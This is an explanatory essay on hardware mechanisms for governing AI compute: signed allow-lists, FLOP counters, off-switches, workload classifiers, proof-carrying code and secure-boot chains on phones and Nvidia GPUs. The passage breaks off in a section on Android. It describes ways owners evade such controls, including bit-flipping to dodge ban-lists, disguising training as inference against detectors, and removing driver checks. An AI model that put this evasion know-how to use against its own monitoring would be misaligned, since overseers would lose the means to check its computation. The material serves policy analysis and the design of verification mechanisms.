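# Hardware that restricts which AI code can run: technical options and privacy trade-offs

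## What it means for a machine to refuse code

Hardware restrictions on AI are features of a computer chip, or of equipment attached to it, that limit which AI software the chip will run or let outsiders check what it has run. Most proposals concern AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Researchers call these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms" or "on-chip governance", and propose using them to enforce export controls, check large AI developers and verify future treaties. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting with hardware, which is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects and a handful of firms control the making of the advanced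 ones. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules about them could leave nearly all other computers unaffected.

### A model that anyone can download

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3, the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up the trained model. The download is 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that such a release lets other organisations run the model on their own machines and alter it. A week before the release, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that the US government was again considering a ban, and that downloadable weights could make one nearly impossible to enforce. Notebookcheck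 pointed out after the release that a ban would not bring back the copies people already hold.

Suppose the ban passes anyway and later AI chips can enforce it. Someone downloads Kimi K3 and starts it on a machine large enough to hold it, and the chip halts. To do this, the chip must store a description of what it may run, compare the file with that description, and check that the description came from the authority rather than the user.

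A chip that checked only programs would allow both approved and banned AI models, because the same program can run either. A program is a list of instructions for a processor, while a model's weights are data, like the pixels of a photograph. A fairly general program reads the weights and tells the chip which numbers to multiply. Kimi K3's file averages about four and a half bits per number, and apart from labels that a user can edit, those bits look much like any other model's.

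Manufacturers already have control over firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own components. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with secure boot, which checks signatures at start-up, runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, while users can easily modify or replace ordinary software. It also notes that each accelerator in a large job, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that human inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one, whereas at a nuclear plant they can measure how far the operator has enriched uranium.

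It also matters whether the person is training the model or running it. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly against data until the outputs improve. Running a model, or inference, means using the weights unchanged to produce an answer. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise. A single Nvidia H100 would need about 160 years to perform that many operations at the peak rate Petrie and Aarne give, 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Developers therefore spread training over thousands of chips; Meta used 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions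 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how people use models would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster of chips. The person with Kimi K3 is running a model, which is harder to restrict than training one.

### Who tells the chip

A chip can distinguish a genuine list of approved software from a forged one by means of a digital signature. This rests on two pieces of mathematics. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits, for the common function SHA-256) that changes if any bit of the file changes. A key pair consists of a secret key, *sk*, which its holder never shares, and a public key, *pk*, which anyone may see. The authority writes its list *m* and computes the signature

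*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)).

The chip receives *m* and *s*, computes H(*m*) itself and evaluates Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*). The result is "true" only if someone with the secret key signed exactly that list. If the machine's owner adds one model to the list, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

This works only if the chip has the right public key. If *pk* were stored in ordinary memory, the owner could replace it with another public key and sign any list. Manufacturers therefore fix keys in the silicon, in a small part of the chip called the root of trust, on which every later check depends. Ansari reports that the H100 already has a root of trust, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture.

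Whoever holds the secret key that matches the key in the silicon decides what the chip will accept. For firmware today, that is normally the manufacturer. Several parties could also share control. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which a chip accepts an update only when *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it. With five governments and *k* = 3, no government could change the rules alone, but any three could change them over the objections of the other two.

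### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Much of the writing on this subject conflates three things that hardware might do. Monitoring lets someone see what chips are doing. Verification lets a chip's user prove a claim about the chip's work to someone else. Enforcement stops or limits the work. Ansari sorts the whole field into these three categories, and the distinction matters because a system can do any one of them without the others.

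Suppose a company has 16,000 AI chips and a rule limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could monitor the company by reading its electricity meter and roughly estimating the FLOP from the large, steady load. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and reading the meter does not stop a run that exceeds the limit.

Another design replaces the meter with a guarantee processor, a separate processor attached to each AI chip. It watches the chip and can sign statements about its work. Suppose the company shows the regulator a signed statement that one model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator has good evidence for that claim and learns nothing about the company's other work, but it cannot prevent the next run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a processor and treats enforcing rules as an optional setting.

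Another option is to give each chip only a counter and a switch. The counter starts at 6.25 × 10^20 FLOP, a sixteen-thousandth of the limit, and the switch halts the chip when the counter reaches zero. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design of this kind, with thousands of small blocks on each chip that check for current authorisation. The company cannot break the rule with these chips, and nobody finds out what it ran. The drawback is that the switch stops all work, including weather forecasting as well as model training, and at the H100's peak rate the allowance lasts less than four days.

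A chip that runs only approved work needs enforcement that distinguishes approved work from other work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and uses the category "authorization" for policies under which someone approves in advance what a chip may run. Of the four policies in this category, three act on people and companies: approval of training runs by an authority, identity checks on cloud providers' customers, and licences for developers or users. Only the fourth, firmware-based licensing, acts on the chip, and it switches the whole chip on or off regardless of which model it is running. Current American legislation has a different aim. The Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) describes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as under negotiation within the annual defence bill in November 2026, concerns whether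 exported chips have gone where they should not. So does the location checking that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assesses in *Tracking AI Chips*.

### When the owner is the adversary

Computer security usually protects a machine's owner against outsiders. Hardware that restricts which code can run may instead have to withstand the owner, who can work on the machine directly for as long as necessary. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an otherwise ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation. It warns that commercial versions of these security features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

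Adversaries differ widely in what they can do. A hobbyist has one or a few machines, some spare time, and whatever bypasses other people publish. Most proposals don't target hobbyists. O'Gara and colleagues think it is more feasible and more desirable to focus on the few large developers than on startups and academics, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their scope. If the person in the opening case ran Kimi K3 on a stack of gaming cards, most of these mechanisms would not apply.

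A company trying to evade the restrictions may have money, engineers and thousands of chips, but it also has customers to lose and can be held legally accountable. Ansari expects commercial evaders to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which they can exploit without a laboratory, and thinks current techniques can in principle counter these attacks. Ansari's next category is well-funded groups in permissive countries. These groups could physically attack some chips with commercially available equipment.

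With their specialised laboratories, states can probably defeat the best protective enclosures now available, according to Petrie and Aarne, who find the cost per device difficult to estimate. Ansari answers that such attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in a production run would then have it.

The protection needed depends on whether the adversary minds being caught, as well as on its budget. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has opened it, which should deter a company awaiting inspection or a government that wants to appear faithful to a treaty. It does not deter a government that has openly left the treaty. For that case, Petrie and Aarne require tamper-responsive hardware, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the restriction. Ansari recommends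 tamper evidence as the general standard, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. This seems right for verification, which aims to catch false claims, but it is a weak standard for refusal because the evidence may turn up after the banned model has run.

An adversary can also use an unrestricted chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that older chips would keep working for years with limited guarantees or none. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner, and they suppose that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually find an unconcealed site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but a hundred H100s fit in a twelve-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect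 a treaty to fail first at finding hidden chips.

### How ready the technology is

The April 2026 survey by Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, is the most systematic catalogue of mechanisms among these works. It consolidates the proposals into 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a four-level scale. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

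| Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, data-centre inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters for regulators, proofs of training, off-switches in the chip |
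| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. A national regulator can do a fair amount with billing records, identity checks and the power to make a cloud provider drop a customer. Rival states have no reason to trust each other's records, so they want FLOP counts, proofs of training and off-switches that work inside the chip, all of which still require research. Data-centre inspections and power monitoring, which observe the chip from outside, are exceptions. Inspections rate highly for treaties and are possible now, and power monitoring is possible now in a coarse form.

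Delay is a problem in this account because the mechanisms depend on a few firms and countries dominating chip manufacture. CNAS estimated that development by leading firms would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for the chips to spread, and compares this timeline with scenarios in which manufacturing becomes less concentrated by about 2032 or 2036. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that chips with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so the estimates are not fully independent.

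The readiness ratings come from one author's review of the published literature, without an expert panel or independent assessment. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Secret work at chip firms or intelligence agencies may be more advanced than the published literature shows.

None of the 20 mechanisms is a chip that identifies and blocks a model file. The closest hardware scheme would start a training run only after all the required parties had signed, but no prototype exists. According to Ansari, cloud companies can already refuse to deploy an unlicensed model for a customer, but this does not stop someone from running Kimi K3 on their own machines.

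## What could count as approved AI code

To refuse Kimi K3, or any other model, a chip needs a test that it can carry out on whatever the user has loaded. A law can speak of "safe" or "approved" AI, but someone then has to turn those words into an operation on bits. There are four main candidates:

- An allow-list contains the hashes of approved files. The chip runs a file only if its hash is on the list.
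- A ban-list contains the hashes of forbidden files. The chip runs everything else.
- A measured property is something that the chip, or an instrument beside it, can read while the work goes on. Examples are the total FLOP and whether the workload looks like training.
- A proof is a piece of mathematics that comes with a program and shows that the program meets a written specification. The chip checks the proof before it runs the program.

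Some awkward cases show how these tests differ. Several involve fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data.

| Case | Allow-list | Ban-list | Measured property | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with one bit changed | Refuses it, even if the original is approved | Runs it, even if the original is banned | Treats it like the original | Runs it only if a proof covers the changed version |
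| A harmless fine-tune of an approved model | Refuses it | Runs it | Runs it if the job is small | Runs it only with a new proof |
| A harmful fine-tune of an approved model | Refuses it | Runs it until someone lists it | Runs it if the job is small | Refuses it if the specification rules out the harm |
| A climate simulation that resembles training | Refuses it unless listed | Runs it | May raise a false alarm | Runs it if it has a proof |
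| An approved model given a harmful request | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it | Refuses only if the specification covers the request |

### Lists of fingerprints

With an allow-list, the chip hashes the file and checks whether the hash is on a list that the authority has signed. To pass off a different model as an approved one, a user would need a file with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, each attempt would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 2^256, so in practice a match means that the file is identical to an approved one.

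The same exactness makes a ban-list nearly useless against anyone trying to evade it. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, or about 12.5 trillion bits. Flipping the least significant bit of one weight would almost certainly leave the model's answers unchanged, but it would give the file a new hash. Listing every one-bit variant of this one model would take 12.5 trillion entries of 32 bytes each, or about 400 terabytes, and there are about 8 × 10^25 variants with two changed bits. People also often create new hashes without trying to evade the list, by converting weights to shorter numbers so that a model fits on a smaller machine.

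An allow-list has the opposite fault. It blocks the converted copy and the version that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own medical vocabulary. It also blocks a version fine-tuned to answer questions about building weapons, as intended, but the chip cannot tell the two fine-tuned versions apart. Accepting any file that differs only slightly from an approved one would not help, because both versions may differ slightly, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave.

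The authority could instead test each fine-tune and add the harmless ones to the list. That might be manageable for a few large developers, but it would be much harder for everyone who adapts an open model. It would be harder still if the list had to cover ordinary programs, because a climate scientist who changes one line of a simulation and recompiles it creates a new file that would need its own approval.

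Neither list helps when an approved model receives a harmful request. Suppose someone asks a model to find the security holes in a company's server. The request may come from the company's own staff or from a thief, but the chip holds the same weights and does the same arithmetic in both cases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of models at all. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some precautions make sense at the level of the model, while others belong to the system around it or the setting in which people use it. That seems right, and it limits what any list of models can do.

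### Measuring the workload

Changing a single bit changes a hash but not the amount of arithmetic, so a FLOP limit avoids the brittleness of a hash. But it measures only the amount of computation, and a harmful fine-tune of an approved model can need a tiny fraction of the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's rule. A fixed limit that at first applies only to the leading models also soon applies to many of the models behind them. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that multiplies it by ten in about 20 months.

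A more ambitious approach is to identify the kind of work a GPU is doing from its power draw, temperature or memory use. This is done with a classifier, a program that learns to tell kinds of work apart from labelled recordings of these measurements. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

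The experiment behind that figure, reported in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a classifier could identify which neural network was running, not whether it could tell AI from other work such as a climate simulation. All 3,430 labelled jobs in the experiment were deep-learning jobs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, had sorted the same jobs into 26 types of network, mostly for analysing images, in the hope of helping data centres run more efficiently. MIT set a target of 95% accuracy for the challenge and suggested that the results could help match users' jobs to suitable hardware.

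Weiss and colleagues took seven readings from each GPU, cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows, and gave standard classifiers the average or the spread of the readings in each window. This raised the best accuracy from 90% to at least 95%. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because recordings of the same job could have ended up in both the training and test sets. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, and the researchers appear to have split the data by recording rather than by job. The experiment also didn't include any attempts to disguise a job.

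Even a classifier that really was 95% accurate at finding banned work would be a poor trigger for an automatic switch, because banned jobs are presumably rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 jobs are banned and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both banned and permitted jobs. It catches 95 of the 100 banned jobs. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 9,900 permitted jobs, which makes 495 false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are banned, *s* the share of banned jobs that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags, then

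share of alarms that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that share is 95 out of 590 alarms, or 16%. This could still help an inspector, who would have 590 jobs to look into instead of 10,000. But a chip that halted at every alarm would stop about five legitimate jobs for each banned one. Even with 99% accuracy on both banned and legitimate jobs, half the alarms would be false. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of jobs are banned. If only one job in a thousand were banned, the 95% classifier would raise about 500 false alarms for nine or ten correct ones.

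Two experiments in 2026 tested something much closer to what a regulator would want to know. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to measure the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings from 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. Training was especially easy to recognise because it includes a step in which the chip updates the weights. The probe needs no cooperation from the chip's operator, who could falsify the readings from Nvidia's own software.

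*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used those software readings but covered more hardware, with nine GPU models from four generations. Its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across all of them.

Both experiments also tested disguised workloads, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had listed as unsolved. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of making training look like inference, each against a detector that had not seen that disguise. The detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, though the researchers do not consider their four attempts a full test. The telemetry study went through five rounds of evasion and response with 20 families of disguise. On the hardest unfamiliar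 workloads, detection accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. If all 100 banned jobs in the example used a disguise that the detector caught 48% of the time, correct alarms would fall from 95 to 48, while false alarms would stay at 495.

These results make workload classification look more promising than it did in 2024, at least for finding undeclared training. However, the power measurements come from one GPU at a time, and a large training run uses thousands. The method would also do little about the person running Kimi K3, because even a classifier that correctly labeled that work as inference would give an approved model the same label.

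### Programs that carry their own proofs

A proof could in principle establish something about what a program does, which neither a hash nor a power reading can. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. The owner of a machine publishes a specification, and anyone who wants to run a program on the machine must supply a proof that the program meets it. The machine checks the proof against the program before running it.

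Suppose a program stores 100 numbers in a reserved stretch of memory, and the specification forbids it to write anywhere else. The proof shows that every instruction that writes to position *i* does so only when *i* is at least 0 and less than 100. The machine's owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program. If someone later adds an instruction that writes to position 5,000, no valid proof can cover it, so the machine refuses the program. A proof that a chip carried out a computation correctly (zero-knowledge proofs are one kind) does not show that the program is safe, since a chip can run a dangerous program correctly.

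Necula's original applications were modest properties such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed extending the idea to advanced AI. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. In their plan, GPUs would be physically unable to run any program that did not carry a proof of compliance. The argument has roughly these premises:

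1. No AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. A simple program can check a proof cheaply, even if the proof was very hard to find.
3. People, with help from AI, can write the properties they want as formal specifications.
4. AI will soon be able to write programs and find proofs that they meet such specifications.
5. Developers can turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, about which such proofs are possible.
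6. Engineers can build hardware that runs only proved code, and governments can require it of everyone who supplies powerful chips.

A GPU could then refuse any harmful program covered by the specification, including an altered open-weight model. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. But a chip could detect only that nobody had supplied a proof, not that none exists. A missing proof may mean that the program is dangerous or that the proof is too long for anyone to find.

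The premise that checking a proof takes little computation is well supported. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, that is about 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A machine could also record which proofs it had checked, so that it checked each program only once. Under the proposal, an AI would be allowed to write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

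### How well machines now write proofs

The prediction that AI would learn to write proofs about software has turned out largely correct. Before AI could help, such proofs took a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the correctness proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a proved-correct compiler for the programming language C, took about three person-years.

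Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to prove that one stage of another compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A proof for a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months, served as a template. Paraskevopoulou gave the agent guidance but wrote none of the proof. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On the part that required both a program and its proof, the agent succeeded on 98.1% of entries.

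Some proved software is also in commercial use. The project behind the Lean language lists a component that Amazon uses to add privacy-protecting noise to data, with more than 12,000 lines of proof (Lean, 2026). It also lists work in progress on Microsoft's main cryptographic library. But *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, describes proved code as still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production.

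A proof also covers only what its author has modelled. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a proved version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A GPU that admitted only proved programs would need the same confidence in its proof checker, firmware and circuits. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list a rigorous framework for such hardware among the problems still to solve.

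### Whether anyone can specify "safe"

A common objection to proving things about programs comes from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory. It states that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never prints the secret password". For any program *M*, we could build a program *Q* that runs *M* with its output switched off and then prints the password. *Q* prints the password exactly when *M* eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell, for every *M*, whether *M* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

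The theorem does not by itself rule out the proposal, because a checker does not have to answer correctly about every program. It can run only the programs that come with a valid proof and refuse all others, including harmless ones whose developers could not find a proof. Developers can write their programs in ways that make proofs easier to find. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no chip has, but this makes little difference in practice because 80 gigabytes of memory can be in 2^640,000,000,000 different states, too many to check one by one.

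The premise that people can write the specification is in more trouble. Let *f* be a language model, so that *f*(*x*) is its answer to the request *x*, and let *H* be the set of harmful answers. The specification would be

for every request *x*, *f*(*x*) is not in *H*.

The weights and the program define *f* exactly, but nobody knows how to define *H*. The same paragraph on growing a virus may belong in a vaccine laboratory's manual or give a terrorist the missing piece. A second neural network, trained to recognise harmful answers, could define *H*, but its mistakes would then become part of the specification, and the proof would show only that the model never gives an answer that the second network flags.

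Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate the question of how to specify "Don't harm humans", and answer that easier specifications are already worth having, such as one that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a good argument for proving that software meets its specification, including the firmware that enforces a chip's rules, but it doesn't settle whether the chip should run Kimi K3. For a language model, the hard part has always been defining what "correct" means. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the work on software in general moves to this step as proofs become easier to produce.

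*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme for governing AI agents that works within this limit. Hardware attests to facts, such as which model ran and how much computation it used. A separate process determines whether the agent did harm, and the people affected can challenge its findings. This division of labour looks sensible, but the process can assess harm only after the computation has run. For that kind of reason, the scheme does not cover catastrophic and irreversible harm.

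The proposal also depends on moving AI out of neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models appear too messy for easy proofs. They expect other AI systems to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, perhaps with little loss of speed. They also acknowledge a worry about timing, because an AI that can put all its knowledge into code may have to be at least as capable as a human. Until that works, a GPU that required proofs of good behaviour would not run Kimi K3 or any other large language model, whoever made it. It presumably could not be used to train new ones either, since training means running a network about which nobody has yet proved anything.

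### A safety certificate for models

A forum post from August 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes a weaker requirement than a mathematical proof. A GPU would load a model's weights only if the model had a certificate of compliance with some safety standard. The post compares these certificates to the ones websites use for encrypted connections, which browsers check before treating a site as secure. The proposal responds to a worry that open-weight models will soon be capable of large cyberattacks, without the monitoring that companies apply to models on their own servers.

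Approving AI code as safe would be harder than issuing a basic website certificate. The authority that issues the certificate checks that the applicant controls the site's address, which a computer can do in seconds, but does not check that the site is honest. According to the proposal itself, nobody has yet worked out how to establish that a model is safe.

The post therefore suggests certifying instead that a model is the unaltered original. This assumes that AI companies generally build reasonable safeguards into the models they release, so the main danger comes from people who remove them. The rule is in effect an allow-list, and it brings back the hospital's problem. The author asks whether it would hold back research and "innocent tinkering", and suggests applying it only to dangerously powerful models. Someone would then have to measure how powerful each model was before the chip could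 apply the right rule. If the list included every original release, an unaltered copy of Kimi K3 would run.

The author also doubts that Nvidia would want to limit what its customers can run, and does not know who should issue the certificates. These questions of incentives and agreement seem bigger to the author than the technical ones, partly because a prototype the author built already runs on AMD's technology for protecting programs in memory. An older forum scheme, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, is more cautious about the technology. It targets very large deployments that few small research groups would ever reach, and it disclaims any protection against an extremely capable owner who has both the hardware and the software.

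The newer proposal would ideally put the check in CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs. It would rely on the fact that new chips need recent versions of CUDA. A commenter replied that it would be better to build the check into the chip, as Apple does with processors that refuse software Apple has not signed.

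## Signed software and locked devices

An iPhone checks software signatures from the moment it powers on, a technique called secure boot. The program that checks signatures is itself software, so something must check that program first. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain of checks that starts from code nobody can alter.

1. The main processor runs code from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents Apple fixes when it makes the chip. Nothing checks this code.
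2. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key. The processor uses it to check the signature on the next program, iBoot, and loads iBoot only if the signature is valid.
3. iBoot checks the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and starts it.

If a check fails, the phone stops, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

If one stage is genuine and checks the next correctly, the next is genuine too. A flaw in any stage therefore undermines every stage after it. A flaw in the first stage is the worst, because that stage is stored in read-only memory and cannot be updated. In 2018 researchers published such a flaw in the Nintendo Switch game console. Nintendo could fix it only in consoles it had not yet made.

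Some manufacturers instead store the public key in fuses, which are microscopic links burned once to record ones and zeros. Fuses take up space, so they may hold only the key's hash, while the key itself arrives with the software. The chip hashes the key it receives and, if the result matches the stored hash, uses the key to check the software's signature.

A signature check alone does not stop the owner from installing older firmware, because old signatures stay valid. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets unsigned code run, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 8. The owner could reinstall version 7, which passes the check, and use the flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe the remedy, rollback protection. The chip keeps a number *c* in secure memory and runs only firmware whose version number is greater than *c*. Once *c* is 7, version 7 no longer runs. The signature also covers the version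 number, so the owner cannot relabel the old file as a newer version.

Rollback protection makes both repairs and restrictions permanent. An owner who preferred version 7 because version 8 slowed down some job cannot reinstall it. CNAS wants AI chips to go further, with a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a milder option for treaties, a counter that can only go up and that advances whenever the device runs without properly signed firmware. The chip would keep working, but an inspector could see the count.

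### From the operating system to the app

Once the kernel is running, it controls which other programs may start. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that all executable code needs a signature made with a certificate from Apple. A certificate is, roughly, a developer's public key signed by Apple, which verifies the developer's identity before issuing it. The system also helps stop apps from loading unsigned code or rewriting themselves. Otherwise, an app could pass Apple's review and then fetch a different program. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* says that outside the European Union, all apps must also come from Apple's store.

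Businesses can write apps for their own staff and distribute them outside the App Store. But the first time someone opens such an app, the phone must confirm with Apple that the app may run, so Apple can still block it.

Macs are less strict than phones. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* describes a signing rule for apps from outside the store, which applies under default settings that the owner can change. Apple could presumably lock Macs just as tightly but chooses not to.

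All these checks apply to executable code, so an approved app can load any model's weights without affecting its signature. Apple's reviewers could reject the app, but their decision is separate from the phone's signature check.

### Where the chain stops on an AI chip

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a similar chain that ends much earlier. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it for two recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. A small security processor starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. It checks and starts loader firmware, which in turn checks and starts the firmware that manages the GPU's resources. The chain ends there, and the GPU is ready for work.

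*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's work from whoever operates the machine. In this mode, all firmware needs a valid signature, but customers can use their existing AI programs and data without modification. The GPU can also give outsiders a signed report about itself (attestation), which identifies the firmware and driver but not the AI model.

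The H100 can check a cryptographic mark on some of the commands it receives before executing them. The key for that mark comes from a secret that the GPU and the customer's software establish at the start of a session. A valid mark therefore shows that nobody altered the commands on their way from the customer, but not that anybody approved them. For the GPU to refuse unapproved work, Nvidia would have to make it require a mark made with the approver's key on everything it runs.

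### Extending the chain to programs and weights

The easiest place to add a check is the driver, the software through which the main processor controls the GPU. The driver could compare each GPU program with a signed list before passing it on. Gu and colleagues also mention Honeycomb, a research system that analyses GPU programs as they load. But the driver runs on the owner's computer, and Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs in the operating system's kernel, so an owner with some skill could remove the check. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such software can provide evidence of what a machine ran, but cannot prevent the owner from running something else.

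Firmware is harder to replace because the owner would need Nvidia's key. Petrie and Aarne report that one processor already on Nvidia's GPUs has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. That makes a firmware check on existing chips plausible if Nvidia agrees to write and sign it. However, the owner also has to install it. Rollback protection prevents a return to old firmware, but it doesn't make the owner update. An owner who can tamper with the hardware can also defeat some boot checks.

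A new chip could prevent both workarounds. Its circuits would run only programs that a security processor had released, and this restriction would already be active when the chip left the factory. But such chips would take years to replace older ones.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for organisations that want to protect their models' weights from theft. It would have accelerators check signatures on all the code they execute, including the small programs that make up a workload. The organisation running the chips decides what to approve, so the restriction serves the owner. The standard also warns that if programs are signed one at a time, an intruder who controls the host computer might combine approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. To prevent this, it suggests firmware that checks the order of operations, and larger combined programs verified as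 a whole.

To keep Kimi K3 off AI chips, a government would need the chips to check model weights as well as software, because a signed program can run any model. The chip must therefore identify which bytes in its memory are weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that whoever loads a workload declare whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software, which secure boot has already checked, would then test the declaration and could confirm, for example, that the model had passed a safety evaluation.

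The model's size complicates the check. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes and would fill at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so no single chip would hold the whole file whose hash the authority had signed. The authority could instead sign the hashes of many small blocks. A user might still declare the weights to be something else, such as measurements for a climate simulation, and the software would have to detect the false declaration from how the program used them.

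### Android's developer verification

Android phones are a useful test of what happens when a company adds a lock to devices that people bought without one. Owners have long been able to install apps from outside Google's store, a practice known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it even if they never used its store. Registration costs $25 and requires government identification, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026).

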